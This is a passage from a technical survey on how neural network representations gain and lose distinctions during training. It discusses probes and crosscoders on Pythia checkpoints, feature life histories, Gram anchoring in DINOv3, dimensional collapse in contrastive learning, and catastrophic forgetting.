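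The theory treats the vectors for words and contexts as free variables, as in the unconstrained features model. Earlier work had shown that fully trained vectors in this model closely reflect the concepts in the table if they have at least as many dimensions as there are words. Zhao and Thrampoulidis add that if the loss is squared error and the vectors start out small, training follows the equations of the two-layer linear network, and the model learns a concept in a time inversely proportional to its singular value. In the example, the split between animals and plants would take 58% as long to learn as the narrower ones.

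Real language models don't meet these assumptions. They have far more tokens than dimensions, and they are trained with a cross-entropy loss, for which the timing result is unproven. The table also records only whether a word can follow a context, not how often it does.

Small experiments with cross-entropy agreed with the predicted order. A two-layer transformer trained on template sentences about organisms learned to distinguish animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned narrower groups, such as organisms that live in water, between epochs 40 and 200. In another experiment, two classes appeared in many contexts and two in only one context each. The model began to separate the common classes at step 13, started to recognize the rare ones around step 30 and no longer confused them with each other by step 55. A concept is therefore strong partly because it covers many contexts. In ordinary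 text, this makes it hard to tell whether a model learns a distinction early because the distinction is broad or because it is common.

The evidence about grammar is less direct. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built tables from simple stories and Wikipedia articles, using 1,000 words and 10,000 short contexts from each source. Single concepts rarely matched a category a person would recognize, but combinations of the five to seven strongest matched categories such as past-tense verbs, prepositions, proper names, months and numbers.

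Each concept divides the words into two groups by sign, so five concepts can define up to 32 groups. A few concepts are enough to define a broad class such as verbs, but a narrower class such as past-tense verbs requires more. If a model learns the strongest concepts first, it should learn the broad grammatical classes before the narrow ones. But this part of the evidence comes from decomposing the tables, not from following a model through training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis also found recognizable groups in the fully trained GPT-2.

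### Word categories in Pythia's output embeddings

A more direct test is to look for word categories in real checkpoints, as *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did with Pythia's output embeddings. These are the rows of the model's last weight matrix, one for each token. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of the token's row and the last-layer representation. The rows are weights, not representations of inputs, but they limit what the model can express, because two tokens with identical rows would always get the same probability.

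He and colleagues used 35 categories from the dictionary database WordNet, such as nouns for animals. For each category, they trained a linear probe on two-thirds of the rows to separate tokens in the category from all others, and tested it on the remaining third. They scored each probe by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on tokens inside and outside the category, so guessing scores 0.5.

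In Pythia-160M, the median score over the 35 categories was 0.499 before training and 0.874 at the end. A category counted as decodable once its score was at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its initial value, at three consecutive checkpoints. Nineteen categories became decodable at step 256, and all 35 were decodable by step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training. In Pythia-1B, the categories became decodable between steps 128 and 2,000.

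Simple properties of the tokens don't explain these results. A probe given only properties such as a token's frequency and length predicted some categories well early in training, but from step 512 the output embeddings had a higher median score. In a stricter test that kept variants of a word, such as "dog" and "Dog", together in either the training or the test set, the final median fell to 0.841 and one category never became decodable, but the others became decodable at about the same time as before.

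The study doesn't show that the model learns broad categories before narrow ones. None of the 35 categories is nested inside another, and in Pythia-160M each became decodable at one of only four checkpoints.

The scoring could even hide such an order. Suppose that at some checkpoint the rows distinguish nouns from other tokens but not animals from other nouns. If a fifth of the non-animal tokens are nouns, a probe that labels every noun an animal correctly classifies all the animals and 80% of the other tokens, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.9. The controls do not rule this out, because they match tokens by frequency and form but not by part of speech. A better test would use nested categories, such as nouns, animals and birds, and compare animals only with other nouns.

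### Distinctions that the model can't yet express

The output embeddings can also lag behind the representations they are applied to. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". In Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe on the last-layer representation distinguished singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's verb predictions were still at chance. He et al. found that a similar probe scored 60% before training, so the model had learned most of this distinction in those 512 steps.

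Pythia's learning rate was still rising at that point, because its warmup lasts until step 1,430. Li and colleagues saw the effective rank collapse at roughly the same time. The representations therefore seem to have become coarser, in that they used fewer effective dimensions, just as they gained a distinction that a linear probe could use.

Even at the end of training, the model's outputs did not reliably reflect some distinctions present in its representations. When a prompt asked which of two numbers was greater, a probe on the finished Pythia-6.9B identified the larger number almost perfectly, but the model's output favored the correct number only 63% of the time. A probe on the untrained model had already scored 86%, so in this case random weights preserved most of the distinction.

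The length of the lag also depends on the training settings. He and colleagues trained three small models that differed only in the learning rate of their output embeddings. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the number of steps the typical output-embedding feature took to peak. The gap between what a probe could read and what the model expressed also closed sooner at higher rates, though the final losses were nearly the same. Researchers who use a model's answers to date when a distinction emerged may therefore be dating a change in its output embeddings rather than in its representations.

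### One dictionary for several checkpoints

Probes can find only the distinctions that researchers have labelled in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find features without labels, but a separate dictionary for each checkpoint has its own numbering, so feature 12 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with feature 12 at the next. A *crosscoder* solves this by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. If $x_c$ is the activation vector of a token at checkpoint $c$, the crosscoder computes

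$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c E_c x_c + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_c = D_c f + b_c.$$

The vector $f$ lists how active each feature is for that token, and all checkpoints share it. The encoders $E_c$ and decoders $D_c$ differ between checkpoints, and the $b$ terms are constants. Column $i$ of $D_c$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $c$. Training minimizes the error of the reconstructions $\hat{x}_c$ plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive. If checkpoint $c$ doesn't use feature $i$, column $i$ of $D_c$ can shrink to almost zero. Researchers can therefore see a feature appear or disappear across checkpoints while its index $i$ stays the same.

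A drawback of the crosscoder is that a feature can respond to something that only the latest checkpoint represents, because the formula adds up information from all the checkpoints before determining which features are active.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) applied crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layers of three models with about a billion parameters each. In Pythia, they compared the model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000. They studied subject–verb agreement, on which Pythia's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

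For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would change without the feature. They then divided the three effects by their sum:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
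| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early features tended to respond to particular tokens and later ones to grammatical classes. New features kept becoming important after accuracy levelled off. The shares show when a feature mattered for agreement, which may be later than when the model first represented it.

This order may not contradict the linear theory, even though broad distinctions come first in that theory. A detector for "-ans" may need little more than the identity of the current token, which the model receives as its input. A detector for prepositions has to respond the same way to many different tokens, so the model must learn to ignore their differences. The middle layer may also develop on a different schedule from the output embeddings. In Pythia-1B, the typical WordNet category was already decodable from the output embeddings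 by step 512, or about 1 billion tokens.

In the multilingual model BLOOM, many features early in pretraining responded to only one language, while some later ones responded to several. One, for example, responded to words for "boss" in English, French, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish. The ten most important features for grammatical agreement in each language overlapped more after 341 billion tokens than after 6 billion, especially among languages in the Latin script. Hindi shared fewer of these features with other languages, and those it shared were mostly for punctuation and parentheses. A shared feature doesn't distinguish between its languages, but the model still needs that distinction to write in the right one, so it presumably represents the language elsewhere.

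Bayazit and colleagues interpreted the features by hand and acknowledge that this is somewhat subjective. Features from early checkpoints were especially hard to interpret, which could exaggerate the contrast with the later grammatical ones.

### The life histories of features

Researchers can also train a separate dictionary for each checkpoint and match the features. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues did this at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M in *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026). They treated two features from neighboring checkpoints as the same if their activations on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a feature as born if it had no match at the previous checkpoint, and as having died if it had no match at the next.

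The paper reports that features emerged, died and reorganized about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The spacing of the checkpoints could explain much of this difference. The first comparison covers 1,000 steps, while the other five together cover 142,000. If every comparison had found the same number of new features, the number of new features per step would still have been about 28 times higher in the first comparison than in the rest.

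Broad features lasted much longer than narrow ones. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38% and 0.4%. This fits the finding that early token-specific features lose importance.

However, a narrow feature can seem to disappear even if the model still has it, because the next autoencoder is trained from scratch and may not find it again. Survival rates therefore need to be compared with the share of features that match between two autoencoders trained on the same checkpoint. The study also counted only features that were active on at least 0.5% of the tokens, which excludes features for most individual words.

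About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six later checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues call these carriers. Most were present by step 1,000, and about a third were already weakly active in the untrained network.

To test the carriers' importance, they removed all of them at once and measured how much the loss rose. They compared this with removing similar numbers of less persistent features at the same level of the hierarchy, and of narrow features:

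| Features removed | Rise in loss, Pythia-160M (nats) | Rise in loss, Pythia-410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Less persistent features | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow features | −0.01 | 0.24 |

The carriers mattered most in both models. The difference between carriers and less persistent features is clear in Pythia-410M but uncertain in Pythia-160M, where their 95% intervals overlap.

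The tokens a carrier responded to changed little after step 1,000, but its direction kept changing. When Stecher and colleagues replaced the carriers' directions in the final Pythia-160M with those from step 1,000, the loss rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the carriers. A model can therefore keep a distinction while changing the direction that represents it.

By the end of training, 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M were connected to a carrier through chains of features that were active on many of the same tokens. The chains ran from broader features to narrower ones in later layers, and many of the narrower features appeared later in training. This is some evidence that narrow features develop within broad ones. But a "broad" feature here is one that is active on many tokens, and it need not represent a broad category of meaning. For example,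 the carriers with the largest effect on the loss marked boundaries between bytes of text.

### How much the dictionary decides

The settings of a dictionary can change the apparent life histories of its features. He and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the rows of Pythia's output embeddings at 32 checkpoints and sorted the features by whether they faded early, persisted or emerged late. They repeated this with different numbers of features and different penalties on active features:

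| Model | Number of features | Penalty | Fade early | Persist | Emerge late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 0.4 | 43% | 1% | 55% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| Pythia-160M | 8,192 | 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |
| Pythia-1B | 8,192 | 0.3 | 41% | 22% | 37% |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.3 | 24% | 64% | 11% |

The three dictionaries for Pythia-160M describe the same weights, but almost no features persist in one and most persist in another. Refitting a dictionary with a different random seed changed these shares by only about one percentage point, so a result can be repeatable and still depend on the settings.

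The measured share of features that fade early also depends on the choice of checkpoints. It fell from 24% to 0.02% when He and colleagues left out all Pythia-1B checkpoints before step 256.

Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary, so the number of features in it doesn't measure how many distinctions a model makes. The timing of the largest changes is more reliable. He and colleagues fitted 21 dictionaries to Pythia models, and in 20 of them the main reorganization of the output embeddings fell between steps 512 and 1,600. In measurements made without a dictionary, the fastest movement also came early in training, just before this period.

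## When further training makes representations coarser

Training can also remove distinctions that a network already had. Earlier sections described an image classifier whose information about fine classes rose and then fell, and language models whose effective rank fell late in pretraining. Other cases include image models trained for a very long time and networks later trained on new data. In such cases, a distinction may have disappeared from the representation or only become harder to read out, and the experiments don't always show which.

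### Image models that lose local detail

A vision transformer cuts an image into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. It also computes a class token, a vector that represents the whole image. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) used self-distillation to train such a model, with 6.7 billion parameters, on unlabelled images. In self-distillation, a "student" network learns to predict the outputs of a "teacher" whose weights are a running average of the student's. One part of the loss compares the class tokens of different crops of an image. Another part, called iBOT, hides some patches from the student, which has to predict the teacher's outputs for them.

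Two linear readouts were fitted to the model's output vectors during its one million training steps. The first identified an image's ImageNet class from its class token, and its accuracy rose throughout. The second used the patch vectors to label the objects in a photograph (segmentation), and its score peaked at about 200,000 steps, then fell below its early level. The segmentation score of a model with about a billion parameters also declined after its peak.

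At 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch formed a smooth, compact area around it. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches had also become similar to it. The patch vectors also moved closer to the class token, which suggests that they contained more information about the whole image.

Patch vectors can become more similar without losing the distinctions between them. Suppose each vector is the sum of a local part of length 1 and a part shared by all patches in the image. If the local parts of two patches are at right angles to each other and to the shared part, and the shared part's length grows from 0.5 to 2, the cosine between the patches rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A linear readout could still discard the shared part. A growing shared part can't be the whole explanation in DINOv3, though, because the linear readout's score also fell.

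Siméoni and colleagues countered the decline with *Gram anchoring*. They take an early checkpoint of the teacher and penalize the student for changing the similarities between patches:

$$L_{\text{Gram}} = \lVert X_SX_S^\top - X_GX_G^\top\rVert_F^2.$$

The rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch vectors for one image, scaled to length 1, and the rows of $X_G$ are the early checkpoint's. For either matrix, each entry of $XX^\top$ is the cosine similarity between two patch vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves these similarities unchanged, so the student can still change its features as long as it preserves the similarities.

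They added this loss only after a million steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The table compares anchors on ADE20k, a set of labelled scenes. The segmentation score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class as a percentage of their combined area, averaged over classes.

| Anchor | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 50.3 |
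| Step 200,000 | 88.0% | 53.6 |
| Step 200,000, images at double resolution | 88.0% | 55.7 |
| Step 100,000, images at double resolution | 87.9% | 55.7 |

An anchor from step 1,000,000 worked less well because its similarities had already degraded. Doubling the resolution of the anchor's images may do more than repair the degradation, since larger images give the anchor more detail than the student gets. *HERO* (2026) describes a tissue-image model that uses the same remedy, again with an anchor from step 200,000.

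The fast recovery suggests that earlier layers still carried the local detail and that the last layers no longer passed it on in a usable form. To confirm this, researchers would have to fit the segmentation readout to each layer of the degraded model.

### Does the decline affect other methods?

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning*, found a gap between the best and the last checkpoint in all sixteen self-supervised methods they tested. The gap also appeared when they trained and tested a model on the same collection of images, so overfitting to the training images is not the cause.

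The size of the decline between a better checkpoint, selected without using labels, and the final one varied greatly across the sixteen methods. On the COCO-Stuff dataset, MoCo v3's score fell from 30.9 at the selected checkpoint to 15.1 at the final one, while SwAV's fell from 41.0 to 40.8. The average difference across all the methods was 3.0 points, but the median was only 0.7, so a few methods account for most of the decline.

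The decline also occurred when Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for segmentation instead of fitting only a linear readout. This is some evidence that a poor match between the readout and the features doesn't fully explain the decline, because fine-tuning can change the features themselves.

They attribute the decline to one of two changes in the patch vectors, depending on the method. In MoCo v3, the vectors came to use fewer dimensions. In DINO, a predecessor of DINOv3, clusters of patches became less separated relative to the spread within them. The diagnosis of DINO is doubtful because it relies on a measure that combines separation and effective rank, and for DINO this measure did not correlate significantly with segmentation scores on three of the four datasets.

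### Detail that remains readable but no longer matches

In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more directly what patch vectors lose. They trained vision transformers of four sizes for 300 epochs, with and without the iBOT loss, and measured two kinds of local information at several layers. First, they tested how well a linear decoder could recover each patch's colors and textures from its vector. Then, in a matching test, they enlarged a crop of an image and checked whether each patch of the crop was most similar to a patch from the correct area of the original.

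In the two smaller models, iBOT lowered matching accuracy at the last layer by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points, but colors and textures remained about as easy to decode. In the two larger models, it raised matching accuracy by 3.3 and 4.0 points, but colors and textures became harder to decode from the last layer. These are mainly comparisons between two ways of training, not between early and late checkpoints, but several matching scores of the smaller iBOT models also fell over long stretches of training.

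The smaller models therefore kept information that the matching test could not use, probably because cosine similarity depends mostly on the strongest directions, whereas a linear decoder can amplify weak ones. For the larger models, the result shows only that a linear decoder recovers less. A nonlinear decoder might still recover the missing detail.

Gram anchoring did not restore both kinds of information together. In the second-smallest model, an anchor from an earlier iBOT checkpoint raised matching accuracy from 24.8% to 30.1%, and one from a model trained without iBOT raised it to 40.8%. Neither anchor had much effect on how well colors and textures could be decoded. In the second-largest model, the anchor without iBOT made colors and textures easier to decode but reduced matching accuracy. Weng and colleagues' tentative explanation for the difference is that an anchor can restore only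 the information its own similarities contain.

### Directions that lose their variance

In *dimensional collapse*, the representations of different inputs remain different but vary along only a few directions. It is common in self-supervised learning. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR train a network to give altered versions of an image similar embeddings. They also push the embeddings of different images apart, because the easiest way for the network to match the altered versions is to give every image the same embedding. This prevents that complete collapse, but dimensional collapse can still occur. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and found almost no variance along some directions of its 128-dimensional embeddings.

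Strong alterations can cause this. For a linear network with one weight matrix $W$, Jing and colleagues derive

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = W(\Sigma_0 - \Sigma_1),$$

where $\Sigma_0$ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and $\Sigma_1$ the corresponding covariance of the differences between two versions of the same image. If an alteration changes some property more than the property varies between images, $\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1$ is negative in that direction and the weights shrink. Suppose the two covariances stay fixed and equal 1 and 1.5 along one direction. The weights along it then shrink as $e^{-0.5t}$, to 0.7% of their initial size at $t=10$. Large random changes of color, for example, would teach the network to ignore color.

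Weak alterations can also lead to dimensional collapse if the network has two or more layers. When two linear layers have aligned and equal strengths $\sigma$ along a direction, and $\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1$ has a positive value $x$ there, both strengths follow

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt} = x\sigma^3.$$

Strong directions grow much faster than weak ones, as in the two-layer network that learned about plants and animals. With $x=1$, starting strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.115 at $t=12$. If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the ratio between the embedding variances rises from 16 to about 5,800, and the effective rank falls from 1.25 to 1.002. As in the toy model of pretraining, neither direction has lost variance, so the distinction remains but is vulnerable to noise. Strong alterations, by contrast, remove variance that the random initial weights provided.

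The most common protection is a *projector*, a small network between the representation and the loss that researchers discard after training. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR with and without one, and the representation collapsed only without it. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) suggests that this is because the projector learns to cancel the directions in which alterations move the representation. Stronger alterations lower the rank of the projector's weights. A distinction can therefore disappear from the projector's output but survive in the layer before it, which is the layer researchers use.

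Other protections act on the weights or the loss. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that regularizing only the last layer's weights reduces the collapse in networks without a projector. Barlow Twins and VICReg penalize redundancy between the dimensions of the embedding. In Dai and colleagues' comparison on COCO-Stuff, the final checkpoints of both were only 0.5 points behind the selected ones, which is consistent with the penalty protecting them. MoCo v3 also differed from them in architecture, so comparing it with them does not isolate the effect of the penalty.

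### Units that stop responding

A network trained on one task after another can gradually become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call *loss of plasticity*. Inactive units are one possible cause. If a ReLU unit outputs zero for every input, its slope is also zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient. The unit stays inactive unless earlier layers change its inputs.

Inactive units also limit the rank of the representation. If 400 of a layer's 512 units are inactive, its representations can vary along at most 112 directions. But a layer can have low rank without any inactive units. If all 512 units always rise and fall in proportion, the effective rank is 1.

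Later layers cannot always undo this kind of coarsening, because ReLU gives exactly the same vector to two inputs that differ only in how far they push units below zero. The theorem that language models almost never merge two prompts does not apply here, since it requires smooth activation functions and ReLU has a kink at zero. A low rank and many inactive units are only warning signs of lost plasticity. To measure plasticity, researchers have to compare how well the trained network and a newly initialized one learn the same new task.

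### How features fade when the task changes

Training on a new task can also damage a network's performance on old ones, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe it through changes in individual features. They represent feature $i$ by a vector $\phi_i$, whose length is the feature's strength, and define its share of the layer's capacity as

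$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}.$$

A feature's share is 1 if it is at right angles to all others. If a layer has two features of length 1 with a cosine of 0.6, each has a share of 0.74. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its share falls to 0.41. A feature can therefore lose capacity by rotating towards others or by shrinking while it overlaps with them. It can also keep its capacity but move away from the direction that later layers read. A new readout can then recover it.

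According to Masip and colleagues, later layers cannot recover lost capacity, and a perfect linear readout requires a feature to be at right angles to all others. That requirement is too strict when there are no more features than dimensions. With feature vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the readout (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second, but it amplifies noise by 25%. If the first feature shrinks to half its length, the readout has to be twice as long and amplifies noise twice as much. So a feature with a low share of capacity may be noisy but still recoverable, unless the layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

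In one theory of forgetting, an old feature that the new task never activates receives no gradient, so it is safe unless weight decay makes it fade. Features that remain active but are no longer useful are at greater risk. In simulations with five successive tasks, forgetting was worst when the tasks activated the same features but used them differently. Deeper networks also lost more capacity.

Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes in turn, with a separate output layer for each pair, and followed its features with a crosscoder. In the second-to-last layer, a task's most important features faded, meaning their vectors got shorter, as the network learned later tasks. Their overlap changed little, but accuracy on the old tasks fell. A new readout built from the features' new directions restored accuracy on the first task but improved it only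 slightly on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause of the drop.

The distinctions may still have been present, however. The new readout weighted each feature by its original importance, whereas a linear probe trained on images from the old tasks could give more weight to features that had faded. The two earlier layers in the study also gained capacity during the later tasks. The experiment was small, and its results depend on the crosscoder's imperfect list of features.

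### A language model that learned to forecast

In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) adapted the language model Qwen3-0.6B to predict time series. When they fine-tuned all its weights, the effective rank of its representations of Wikipedia text fell from about 165 to 25, averaged over 28 layers, and the model got worse at predicting text. The effective rank of its representations of time series fell less, from about 50 to 27.

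Roger and colleagues interpret the fall on text as catastrophic forgetting of directions specific to language. The worse predictions show that the model's existing output layer could no longer use its representations of text properly. But neither result shows whether a new readout could still recover distinctions such as singular and plural from the weaker directions. The way they encoded numbers may also have caused part of the damage. They divided the range of values into 1,024 bins and assigned these to the first tokens in the model's vocabulary, so fine-tuning gave a second meaning to tokens that ordinary text also uses.

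Fitting linear probes on text before and after the adaptation could show which distinctions survived. Another test would be to retrain the adapted model briefly on text and see whether it learns faster than an untrained model.

Roger and colleagues also tried LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves the original weights fixed. The model still benefited from its pretraining. A randomly initialized model needed 5.2 times as many steps to match a version with LoRA only in the attention layers, compared with 6.8 times as many to match full fine-tuning. If the added matrices are the only change, removing them restores the original representations of text exactly.
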